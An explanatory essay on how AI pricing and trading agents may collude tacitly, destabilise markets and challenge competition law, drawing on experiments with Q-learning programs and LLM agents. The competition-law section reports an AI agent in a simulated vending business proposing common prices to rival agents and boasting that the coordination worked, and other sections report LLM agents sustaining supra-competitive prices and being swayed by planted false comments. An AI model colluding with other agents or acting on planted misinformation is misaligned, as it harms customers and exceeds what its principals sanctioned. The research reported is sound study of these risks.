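Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. Each earns 10 a week if both keep the price high and 6 a week if they compete. A shop that undercuts while the other's price is still high earns 15 that week. If they set prices only once, each would undercut.

But they face each other every week, so each can follow a simple rule: keep the price high until the other shop undercuts, then charge the competitive price for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight a shop puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. Undercutting brings an extra 5 now and costs 4 in every later week, so neither shop undercuts if

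10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9. A shop that values next week's profit at 90 per cent of this week's easily meets this condition. Software that changes prices every hour makes it easier still, because an hour's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit. Slow detection makes it harder. If the other shop takes two weeks to respond, the cheat earns 15 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.75.

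Economists call this tacit collusion. The condition shows only that high prices can last, since two shops that always compete are also in equilibrium. Which outcome a particular pair of sellers will reach depends on how they learn, and the theory doesn't predict it, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

### How a program learns to punish

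Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. It then corrects the cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

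The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9, and both shops charged the high price last week. Keeping that price is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and the program's estimate for undercutting is also 100. It tries undercutting and earns 15. If the rival answers with a low price, the best estimate in the new situation might be only 80. The estimate for undercutting then falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.9 × 80) = 98.05, and the program goes back to the high price. If the rival had kept its price high, the new situation would still have been worth 100. The estimate would have risen to 100.75, and the program would have undercut again.

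*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two such programs would discover punishment by themselves. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the last pair of prices. The programs had no information about demand at the start and could not communicate. Their profits rose above the competitive level by 70 to 90 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, depending on the settings. In the version studied most closely, the average over 1,000 sessions was 85 per cent.

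High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices mostly returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs had no memory, or put little weight on future profits, profits fell close to the competitive level. Together, these results are strong evidence that punishment kept prices high. The programs never learned a grim trigger, which punishes a single undercut with low prices forever, because they experimented at random so often that one of them would soon have set off an endless price war.

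The main weakness of this result is how slowly the programs learn. In one typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is eight years at one price change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the programs' cooperation was specific to each pair. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, profits dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Profits then recovered much faster than they had first risen, though not quite to the old level.

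### LLMs don't need the training

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. One version added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability, and another added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, and the version that stressed profitability led to near-monopoly profits.

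The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup.

The agents may have kept their prices up for fear of a price war that their rivals would barely have fought. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower under the profitability instructions, and 0.2 cents lower under the others. Some agents also charged more than a monopolist would, which is a mistake even for a cartel.

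In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, about half as far as with the Q-learning programs. So the tendency persisted after two years of improvements in the models, although GPT-5.2 is now a year old.

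When one GPT-4 agent had the profitability instructions and the other had the version that mentioned undercutting, the second agent earned more. Each seller so has a reason to choose the more aggressive instructions, even though both earn less when they both choose them. The kettle shops had the same problem with prices. Sellers who can't see each other's instructions would find it hard to punish a rival for switching.

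### Different software and more sellers

Most of these experiments use identical agents, but real sellers differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several such differences, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

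| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| One LLM, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory. A short-sighted seller cares little about a future price war, and a seller who can't see price cuts can't punish them. More sellers also make cheating more tempting. If four kettle shops shared the same total profits, each would earn 5 a week by cooperating and 3 by competing, so if undercutting still brought 15, δ would have to be at least 0.83. The jump to 36 per cent with three agents is harder to explain, because in Calvano and colleagues' experiment profits fell steadily as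 sellers were added, from 85 per cent of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so the gap in ability did not help customers. But LLMs and Q-learning programs mostly failed to coordinate with each other within 1,000 periods.

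Bichler and colleagues studied a market where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways, including each program with a copy of itself. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. Most of these programs learn only from what each price has earned and don't account for how today's price will affect the rival's next one, so they have no reason to keep prices high. Pairs that could calculate what every other price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods, while pairs without this information typically took 600,000.

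In this market, LLM agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Others saw only a summary and, every 25 periods, chose a set of probabilities from which software drew the prices. Two of these ended up near the competitive price. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still sold above cost. A firm might choose the second set-up just to save money on LLM calls, without realising that it could also make the market more competitive.

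Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market instead of matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents did this without being told to when they chose how much of several goods to supply.

### Sharper buyers

Buyers' agents that always find the lowest price don't solve the problem if every seller's price is high. When Calvano and colleagues made the products perfect substitutes, so that customers cared only about price, Q-learning programs still got more than 77 per cent of the way to monopoly profits.

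Buyers' agents would do better to make undercutting more profitable. If a group of them promised a long contract to whichever kettle shop cut its price first, raising the value of undercutting from 15 to 40, the shops would need a δ of at least 0.88 to keep prices high. Agents could also ask for private quotes, which would hide price cuts from rivals and delay the punishment. An online marketplace could also reward price cuts by showing the cheapest sellers most prominently. The economists Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found in simulations that such rules can help consumers. However, the rules may have to depend on sellers' past behaviour, and a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may have little reason to prevent high prices.

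### Traders who hold back

Traders can also gain by trading less. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth 112 while everyone else expects 100, and each lot they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 lots, the price reaches 108, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price reaches 106 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But either trader could earn 4 × 5 = 20 by buying 4 while the other still buys 3. When both buy less, the price is also less informative, because it reflects half of the good news instead of two thirds.

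Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market of this kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several Q-learning traders know what the asset is worth each period but can't see each other's orders. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is below the asset's average value. A market maker sees the total of the Q-learning and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets a price that keeps its inventory and pricing errors small.

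In some conditions the AI traders learned a price-trigger strategy. If the price moved too far from its expected level under mutual restraint, they all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. This works only if there is little random trading, so that an unusual price probably means someone has cheated. Prices must also be fairly inefficient to begin with, because otherwise the traders' own orders move the price so much that there is little profit left to protect.

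When either condition failed, the traders still earned more than they would have under competition, because they shared a learning bias. Suppose aggressive trading earns 20 on average, but as either 50 or −10 depending on the random orders, while cautious trading reliably earns 18. A program with a learning rate of 0.15 starts with the correct estimate of 20 for aggressive trading. A result of −10 lowers the estimate to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (−10) = 15.5. This is below 18, so the program switches to cautious trading and rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. A result of 50 raises the estimate to 24.5, but then the program keeps trading aggressively until losses bring the estimate below 18. If all the traders make this error, they all trade cautiously and earn more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

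The difference matters for prevention, because reducing random trading strengthens a price trigger but weakens the learning bias. Making traders less patient weakens a price trigger but hardly affects the bias. With either mechanism, the market became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more, and prices strayed further from the asset's true value. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out the paradox that informative prices help traders detect cheating, which strengthens the collusion that makes prices less informative.

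All the AI traders in the main simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings, which probably made collusion easier. In an extension, the traders could choose how advanced their algorithms were, and they sometimes settled on less advanced ones, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. A hedge fund with its own AI researchers might choose to upgrade.

### Market makers that stop experimenting

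Market makers, the firms that quote prices to other traders, may charge too much for a similar reason. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning programs quote prices to 1 million clients, one after another, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. The programs could not punish each other, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

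The programs had trouble learning that undercutting is profitable. A client may refuse to buy for her own reasons, or the asset may turn out to be worth more than she paid, and in either case the program counts the result against the lower price. When prices are high, undercutting is so profitable that the programs learn this anyway. As prices fall, the gain shrinks and takes many more trials to detect, and by then the programs have almost stopped experimenting.

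This explains some odd results. Very small price steps could make prices less competitive, because the programs tried each price less often, although regulators often allow smaller steps to encourage competition. When the risk of trading with better-informed clients rose, the programs raised their prices. When that risk fell, they kept prices where they were, because higher profits at the old price reinforced their choice of it. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level, although in standard theory two should be enough to reach it. Colliard and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Canadian shares in which the entry of more high-frequency market makers had a similar effect.

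More experimenting would also help. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin in which programs that were forced to experiment more set prices closer to the competitive level. But a market maker has little reason to do this voluntarily. In Colliard and colleagues' model, a firm that experiments more gains only until its rival learns to cut prices too.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. Keppo and colleagues report that Assad and colleagues found margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. We would expect this if the software had softened competition. If it had only helped each station estimate demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in the stations'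 pricing. They also couldn't see how the software worked, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

Other evidence is weaker. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in many ways. Several companies now use generative AI to help set prices, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Keppo and colleagues say this use is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Nobody has yet shown that LLM agents sustain tacit collusion in a real market.

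### What competition law can reach

Under American law, illegal price-fixing requires an agreement. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but lets a firm adapt to what its rivals do. If two kettle shops keep prices high only because each fears a price war, neither has normally broken these rules. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have been lenient towards this kind of tacit collusion partly because they thought people would rarely manage it. In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers but almost never when there were four, although some later experiments found more tacit collusion. If software is better at it than people, the case for leniency is weaker.

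Uncompetitive pricing is easier to challenge in law when agents communicate with each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". If two human managers did this, it would be ordinary price-fixing. With agents, a court would also have to decide whether their messages amount to an agreement between the firms that use them, even if nobody at either firm knew about the messages.

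Antitrust law can also apply to shared pricing software and data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current confidential data to set rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Neither measure would stop two shops from separately giving an LLM a list of public prices.

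In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, the department's Daniel Glad warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning means that firms should understand their pricing software, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal. A firm may also have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no.

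Investigators can at least test software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its industry. They could force a price cut, as in the Q-learning experiment, and see whether the program punishes it. For an LLM agent, they would need more than the model and its instructions, because Bichler and colleagues found that the price history the agent receives and how often it acts also affect prices. Even if the program failed, a court would have to tell the firm what to do instead, and it could hardly forbid the firm to react to its rivals' prices.

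Regulators could try to prevent uncompetitive prices without proving that anyone colluded. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting data-sharing and encouraging firms to use different algorithms. They also found that agents based on GPT-5 mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A regulator could require such instructions, but it would have to check their effect on prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make collusion harder, prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

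## Would markets of AI agents be more stable?

AI agents would probably make markets calmer on ordinary days, because they correct pricing errors quickly and seem less inclined than people to copy one another. But they could make rare failures worse, because agents that reason alike or read the same false news can all make the same mistake at once. Even in a stable market, the price of tin should jump when a mine closes, so the concern is large movements that have little to do with what something is worth.

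### A $23 million book

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit flies, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen explains the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

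Each round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose 27 per cent a day. At that rate, the price of a $135 book passes $23 million in 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

Both rules make some sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath. Either rule would have been harmless next to a seller with a fixed price. A maximum price would have prevented the episode, and an LLM would probably notice that no textbook is worth $23 million. But testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

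### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points in minutes, then quickly recovered most of the loss. American regulators identified the main trigger as a mutual fund's automated sale, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over about 20 minutes, the fund's program sold 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

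According to TraderPlanet's extracts from the official report, the program was set to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price. Volume is often a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. If traders passing contracts back and forth raise the volume to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

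The trouble spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, blamed no single culprit and pointed out that markets were already nervous about Europe and buyers were scarce before the big sale began. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

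*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active high-frequency traders kept trading in the same pattern as prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. They normally hold few contracts, and only briefly, so they are poorly suited to absorbing a sale of 75,000.

### When traders make the same mistake

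The programs in both of these cases followed different rules and interacted badly. AI agents could also cause trouble by being too similar. Suppose 1,000 traders each estimate a share's value with a typical error of 10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average estimate is typically wrong by only 10/√1000, or about 0.3. More generally, if N traders have a typical error of σ and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, then

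typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 1,000 estimates is typically wrong by about 7. Adding another million traders hardly helps, because a crowd this correlated is never more accurate than two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of almost 0.7.

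Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. What remained was more similar among the more capable models. Coming from the same developer made no significant difference. But the evidence is limited, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

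Models that behave more alike can still make a market more accurate if their errors are smaller. If the correlation between traders' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while each trader's typical error falls from 10 to 5, the crowd's typical error falls from 7.1 to 4.5.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which LLMs traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more LLMs there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, so their similarity did no harm when they had good information.

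In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the value on its screen was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were LLMs, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. All the LLMs' orders pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed and harmless, but only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did when the comments were false.

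This was a harsh test because the comments told agents to trade on the lower value and nothing contradicted them. Ross and colleagues did not test people, who might have believed the comments too. In a real market, traders with better sources could also profit by buying from the agents that believed the comments. Still, someone trying to mislead many agents at once could post the same story on many of the websites they read.

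### Does diversity matter more than intelligence?

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the stability of a market depends less on how intelligent each agent is than on how the agents differ and how they are connected. If 50 funds run their agents on the same cloud service, an outage stops all 50 from trading, however clever the agents are. Gong also expects the danger to grow disproportionately when agents' autonomy and their dependence on shared suppliers increase faster than firms' ability to supervise the agents. These propositions come from a conceptual model that Gong has not fitted to data, so a regulator can't use them to work out how much diversity is enough.

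An experiment with 14 LLMs suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 20 copies of the same model trade a share for 20 periods. In each period, the share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, while cash earned 5 per cent interest. At the end, the organiser bought back every share for 14. Since 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, the share was worth 14 throughout, which the agents were told in their instructions. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14 for some of the models.

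| Model | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

Twenty identical agents could therefore price the share almost perfectly or miss by most of its value. Mixing models did not reliably reduce the mispricing. In markets with 12 copies each of two models, it was often between the levels seen when each model traded alone, but sometimes it was about as bad as when the more bubble-prone model traded alone.

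This doesn't refute Gong, because the agents were told what the share was worth. In a real market nobody knows that exactly, and 20 copies of even a very good model could all make the same wrong estimate. All 14 models are also much less capable than those of December 2026.

### Human habits, and instructions to drop them

The agents in this experiment had some human biases. They were roughly 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to sell when the share's price was above what they had paid, although the purchase price should make no difference. They also expected trends to continue. A 10 per cent price rise in one period raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by 4 to 6 percentage points, even though the share's value never changed. They acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do, which makes a bad forecast more harmful.

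During bubbles, agents often wrote that the share was overpriced but that they hoped to sell it for more. This can be rational, since buying at 18 is profitable if another trader will pay 20. Agents can therefore keep a bubble going even when they know what a share is worth.

Changing the instructions had large effects on the average price, which was about 17 with the ordinary instructions. It rose to 22 when the researchers encouraged agents to ride the bubble, and fell to 15.4 when they discouraged it. Telling agents to rely on the share's value instead of recent trends lowered it to 14.7. But fewer than half of the 20 corrective instructions made a clear difference. The average price came closest to 14 when the researchers encouraged agents to fear losses, which is itself a bias.

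Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require corrective instructions in commercial trading agents. That would be harder in a real market, because an agent can't rely on a share's value when that value is unknown, and an agent that ignores recent prices also misses what other traders have found out.

### Agents that do as they are told

AI agents can also make markets unstable by following their instructions too closely. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, told LLMs to trade in particular styles, such as following price trends or buying shares that looked cheap. The agents kept to their instructions even when they lost money, and whether bubbles formed depended on the mix of styles.

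Suppose a share trades at 100 and three groups of customers have told their agents to sell if it falls by 5, 8 or 12 per cent. Bad news takes the price to 95. The first group's agents sell, which pushes it to 92. The second group's agents then sell, which pushes it to 88, and the third group's agents sell too. News that justified a fall of 5 has caused a fall of more than 12, although every customer only wanted to limit losses. Agents following these instructions would sell at 88 even though some people would hesitate.

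Stability also depends on the number of learning agents. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) found that a few learning agents in a market behaved almost rationally, while many made it volatile. This is probably because a lone learner faces prices set mostly by others, so what it learns stays true, whereas when most traders are learning, each one keeps changing the prices that the others learn from.

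In a conference panel transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said that in his simulations, trading became synchronised and crises followed once AI made up only about 6 per cent of the market. He gave few details, so this is at best a rough warning. Agents' share of the money on Robinhood's platform is still far below 6 per cent.

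### Are machines calmer than people?

The best evidence that markets of AI agents would be more stable comes from experiments on herding. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a share, and each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two buy, the third should buy too, even if her own evidence is against it, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. Everyone after her faces the same situation. If the share is bad, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two investors both have misleading evidence, and everyone may then buy it. Economists call this an information cascade.

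*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee put LLMs through a herding experiment first run on finance professionals. The LLMs followed their own evidence 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades affected 0 to 9 per cent of the LLMs' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

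Even agents that never copy each other can act alike if they interpret the same news in the same way. How similarly they act depends partly on their data. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor on the Atlanta Fed panel, pointed out that a single online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 datasets. Two funds with the same algorithm could therefore reach different conclusions if they bought different data.

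Automated traders also make it easier to buy and sell. The review *What do we know about high frequency trading* finds that nearly every market rule change that increased high-frequency trading also improved liquidity, because the firms offering to trade could update their prices faster. It adds that events like the flash crash also happened in manual markets, even when designated dealers had a duty to keep trading.

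An agent can also underreact to a real crisis. Kedrosky gave LLMs thinly disguised versions of past financial crises and found that they tended to predict that everything would turn out fine, while overreacting to trivial events. Although a trader steadies the market by holding on through a false alarm, a lender that keeps funding a failing bank increases the eventual loss. Agents' owners can also panic and order them to sell.

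### Batches, pauses and joint tests

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader would gain almost nothing by being a millionth of a second faster, and a burst of sell orders would be matched against all the buy orders that arrived in the same interval. But batching can't help if buyers stay away for several minutes, and it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. Ouyang and Sui's market matched each period's orders at a single price and still had bubbles.

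Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, give buyers more time to return. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. But a badly designed pause can backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors may have rushed to sell before the next halt, and AI agents could do this faster. A pause also helps little if agents only reread the same false story while trading is stopped.

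Hariom Tatsat of Barclays, another member of the Atlanta Fed panel, recommended using models from several vendors. This helps only if those models make different mistakes. Suppose all traders use the same vendor, each has a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The crowd's typical error is then about 7.7. If half of them switch to a second vendor, the crowd's error falls to 5.9 if the two vendors' errors have a correlation of 0.1, but only to 7.4 if the correlation is 0.5. The results from Ross and colleagues suggest that the best models may be closer to the 0.5 case. Each firm also has a reason to choose the best model available, even if the market would be safer with more variety.

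Regulators could test agents together as well as one by one. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that algorithms can each pass an audit and still be dangerous together if they respond to the same events. Suppose a market can absorb sales of 50 million in a day, and each of 20 funds would sell 10 million after a bad inflation figure. Each fund looks safe when tested alone, but together they would try to sell 200 million. A joint test could put many firms' agents in a simulated market and feed them false news. The firms would have to hand over their instructions and data, though, and the results would go out of date whenever a firm changed its model.

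### What regulators make of it

International bodies have mostly warned about similar behaviour and shared suppliers. Gong cites reports on these risks from the Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements. European law already lets supervisors oversee the technology companies that banks depend on most, but it was not written with trading agents in mind.

The Atlanta Fed panel met in May 2026, and its members expressed their own views. The moderator, Robin Lumsdaine, had helped write a report on AI for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. She said that existing regulatory tools might still work, and that AI stood out mainly for its speed, scope and scale.

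Foucault was less confident in economic theory, which regulators usually use to predict what a new rule will do. Theory had failed to predict how the market-making programs in his own experiment would respond to rule changes. He suggested many more experiments with artificial traders to develop a new theory of how they respond to such changes.

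## Would an economy of AI agents be easier to predict?

The answer depends on what one wants to predict. Changes in asset prices would probably become harder to forecast, because agents that forecast well would trade on their forecasts. Totals such as output and inflation could become easier or harder to forecast, depending largely on how alike the agents are. The effects of a new policy are the most disputed. Economists could try the policy on copies of the agents first, but the agents might still respond in ways that economists can't explain from past data or existing theory.

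### Three things to predict

A metals trader wants to know whether tin will cost more next month, but she makes money only if she foresees something that today's price does not already reflect. A finance ministry wants to predict next year's output and inflation, and can ignore most of what happens to tin. If it is also considering a tax on tin cans, it wants to predict how people would behave under a rule that has never existed.

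These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but 10,000 tosses will almost certainly produce between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. If someone swaps in a biased coin, neither fact is much use for predicting its tosses.

### Predicting prices from theory

Parkes and Wellman thought machines might come closer to economic rationality than people do. If so, economic theory should predict their behavior better. Wellman had already seen theory predict prices in a market of programs. In the 2002 Trading Agent Competition, research teams entered programs that acted as travel agents. Eight programs competed in each game, each arranging trips for eight clients. Flights tended to get more expensive during the game, so buying early usually saved money, but a program that did so had to estimate what hotel rooms on those dates would cost. Two hotels each auctioned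 16 rooms for each night.

Thirteen programs predicted the hotel prices, as Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, report. Ten used averages from earlier games and two used machine learning. Walverine, from Wellman's own team, used no past games at all. It looked for the prices at which travellers would want exactly 16 rooms in each hotel each night, by repeating this adjustment:

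new price = old price + α × (rooms wanted − 16)

If α is 2 and travellers want 24 rooms at a price of 80, the next guess is 96. Lange had proposed similar trial and error for his planning board. Walverine had the preferences of its own eight clients, and for the other 56 it used the distribution given in the game's published rules.

Over 60 games, Walverine's opening predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the best machine-learning program, and they were significantly more accurate than those of all the others. One measure of accuracy was how much a client lost because the program planned the trip with predicted prices instead of actual ones. Walverine's loss was 38 per client, on trips with a basic value of 1,000. The loss rose to 48 when the researchers made Walverine ignore flight prices, which affect when people travel and so where hotel rooms run short.

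This is good evidence that equilibrium theory can replace data in a market of programs, provided the forecaster knows everyone's preferences. Under the rules, a trip lost 100 in value for each day it missed a client's preferred dates, and no economist knows real travellers' preferences that precisely. The predictions were also rough, because even the best typically missed a room's price by more than 65 when the average price was about 100. The study had no human traders for comparison, and people in Smith's laboratory markets also ended up close to equilibrium, so the contest can't show that programs are easier to predict than people.

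Good predictions also did not guarantee profits. Walverine came fifth of eight in the final, and the winner, WhiteBear, made the same opening prediction in every game.

The theory cannot always predict prices. A hotel room is useless without flights on the right days, and when buyers need such combinations, there may be no prices at which supply equals demand. A later contestant, described in *RoxyBot-06* (2014), avoided this problem by simulating auctions in which prices only rise. Its calculation therefore always ended, though not necessarily at an equilibrium.

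### What trained agents want

Hadfield and Koh see a gap between economic theory and the behaviour of trained agents, because nobody can be sure what such agents are optimising. Even an economist who knew the reward used in training would not know an agent's utility function, because the agent's behaviour also depends on earlier training and on filters and instructions that users generally can't see.

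The evidence on whether LLMs have stable preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite two 2025 studies. In one, by Mazeika and colleagues, LLMs behaved much as expected-utility theory predicts. The other, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, disputes whether their preferences are stable. LLMs are also trained on economics textbooks, so, as with the matching rules, they may be recalling the right answer instead of working it out.

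Principals can also give their agents preferences that differ from their own, because a tough negotiator gets better terms. Suppose a seller's cost is 30, a buyer's value is 50, and their agents split the difference at 40. If the seller tells her agent that the cost is 44, the price rises to 47. If the buyer also tells his agent that the value is 36, there is no sale. An economist who knew the true cost and value would have predicted a sale at 40. Hadfield and Koh worry that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys gains from trade.

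Even perfect rationality wouldn't always make agents easier to predict, because a game can have several equilibria. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two rational players who meet once both defect. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that if the players are programs that can read each other's code, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, so rationality alone no longer determines the outcome.

### Testing copies in advance

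Economists could put a million copies of an AI agent through a simulated recession to see what it does, which they can't do with a household. Hadfield and Koh point out that such experiments are cheap and that the stakes can resemble those of the real market. Human subjects usually play for small sums, so their choices may not show how they would handle their savings.

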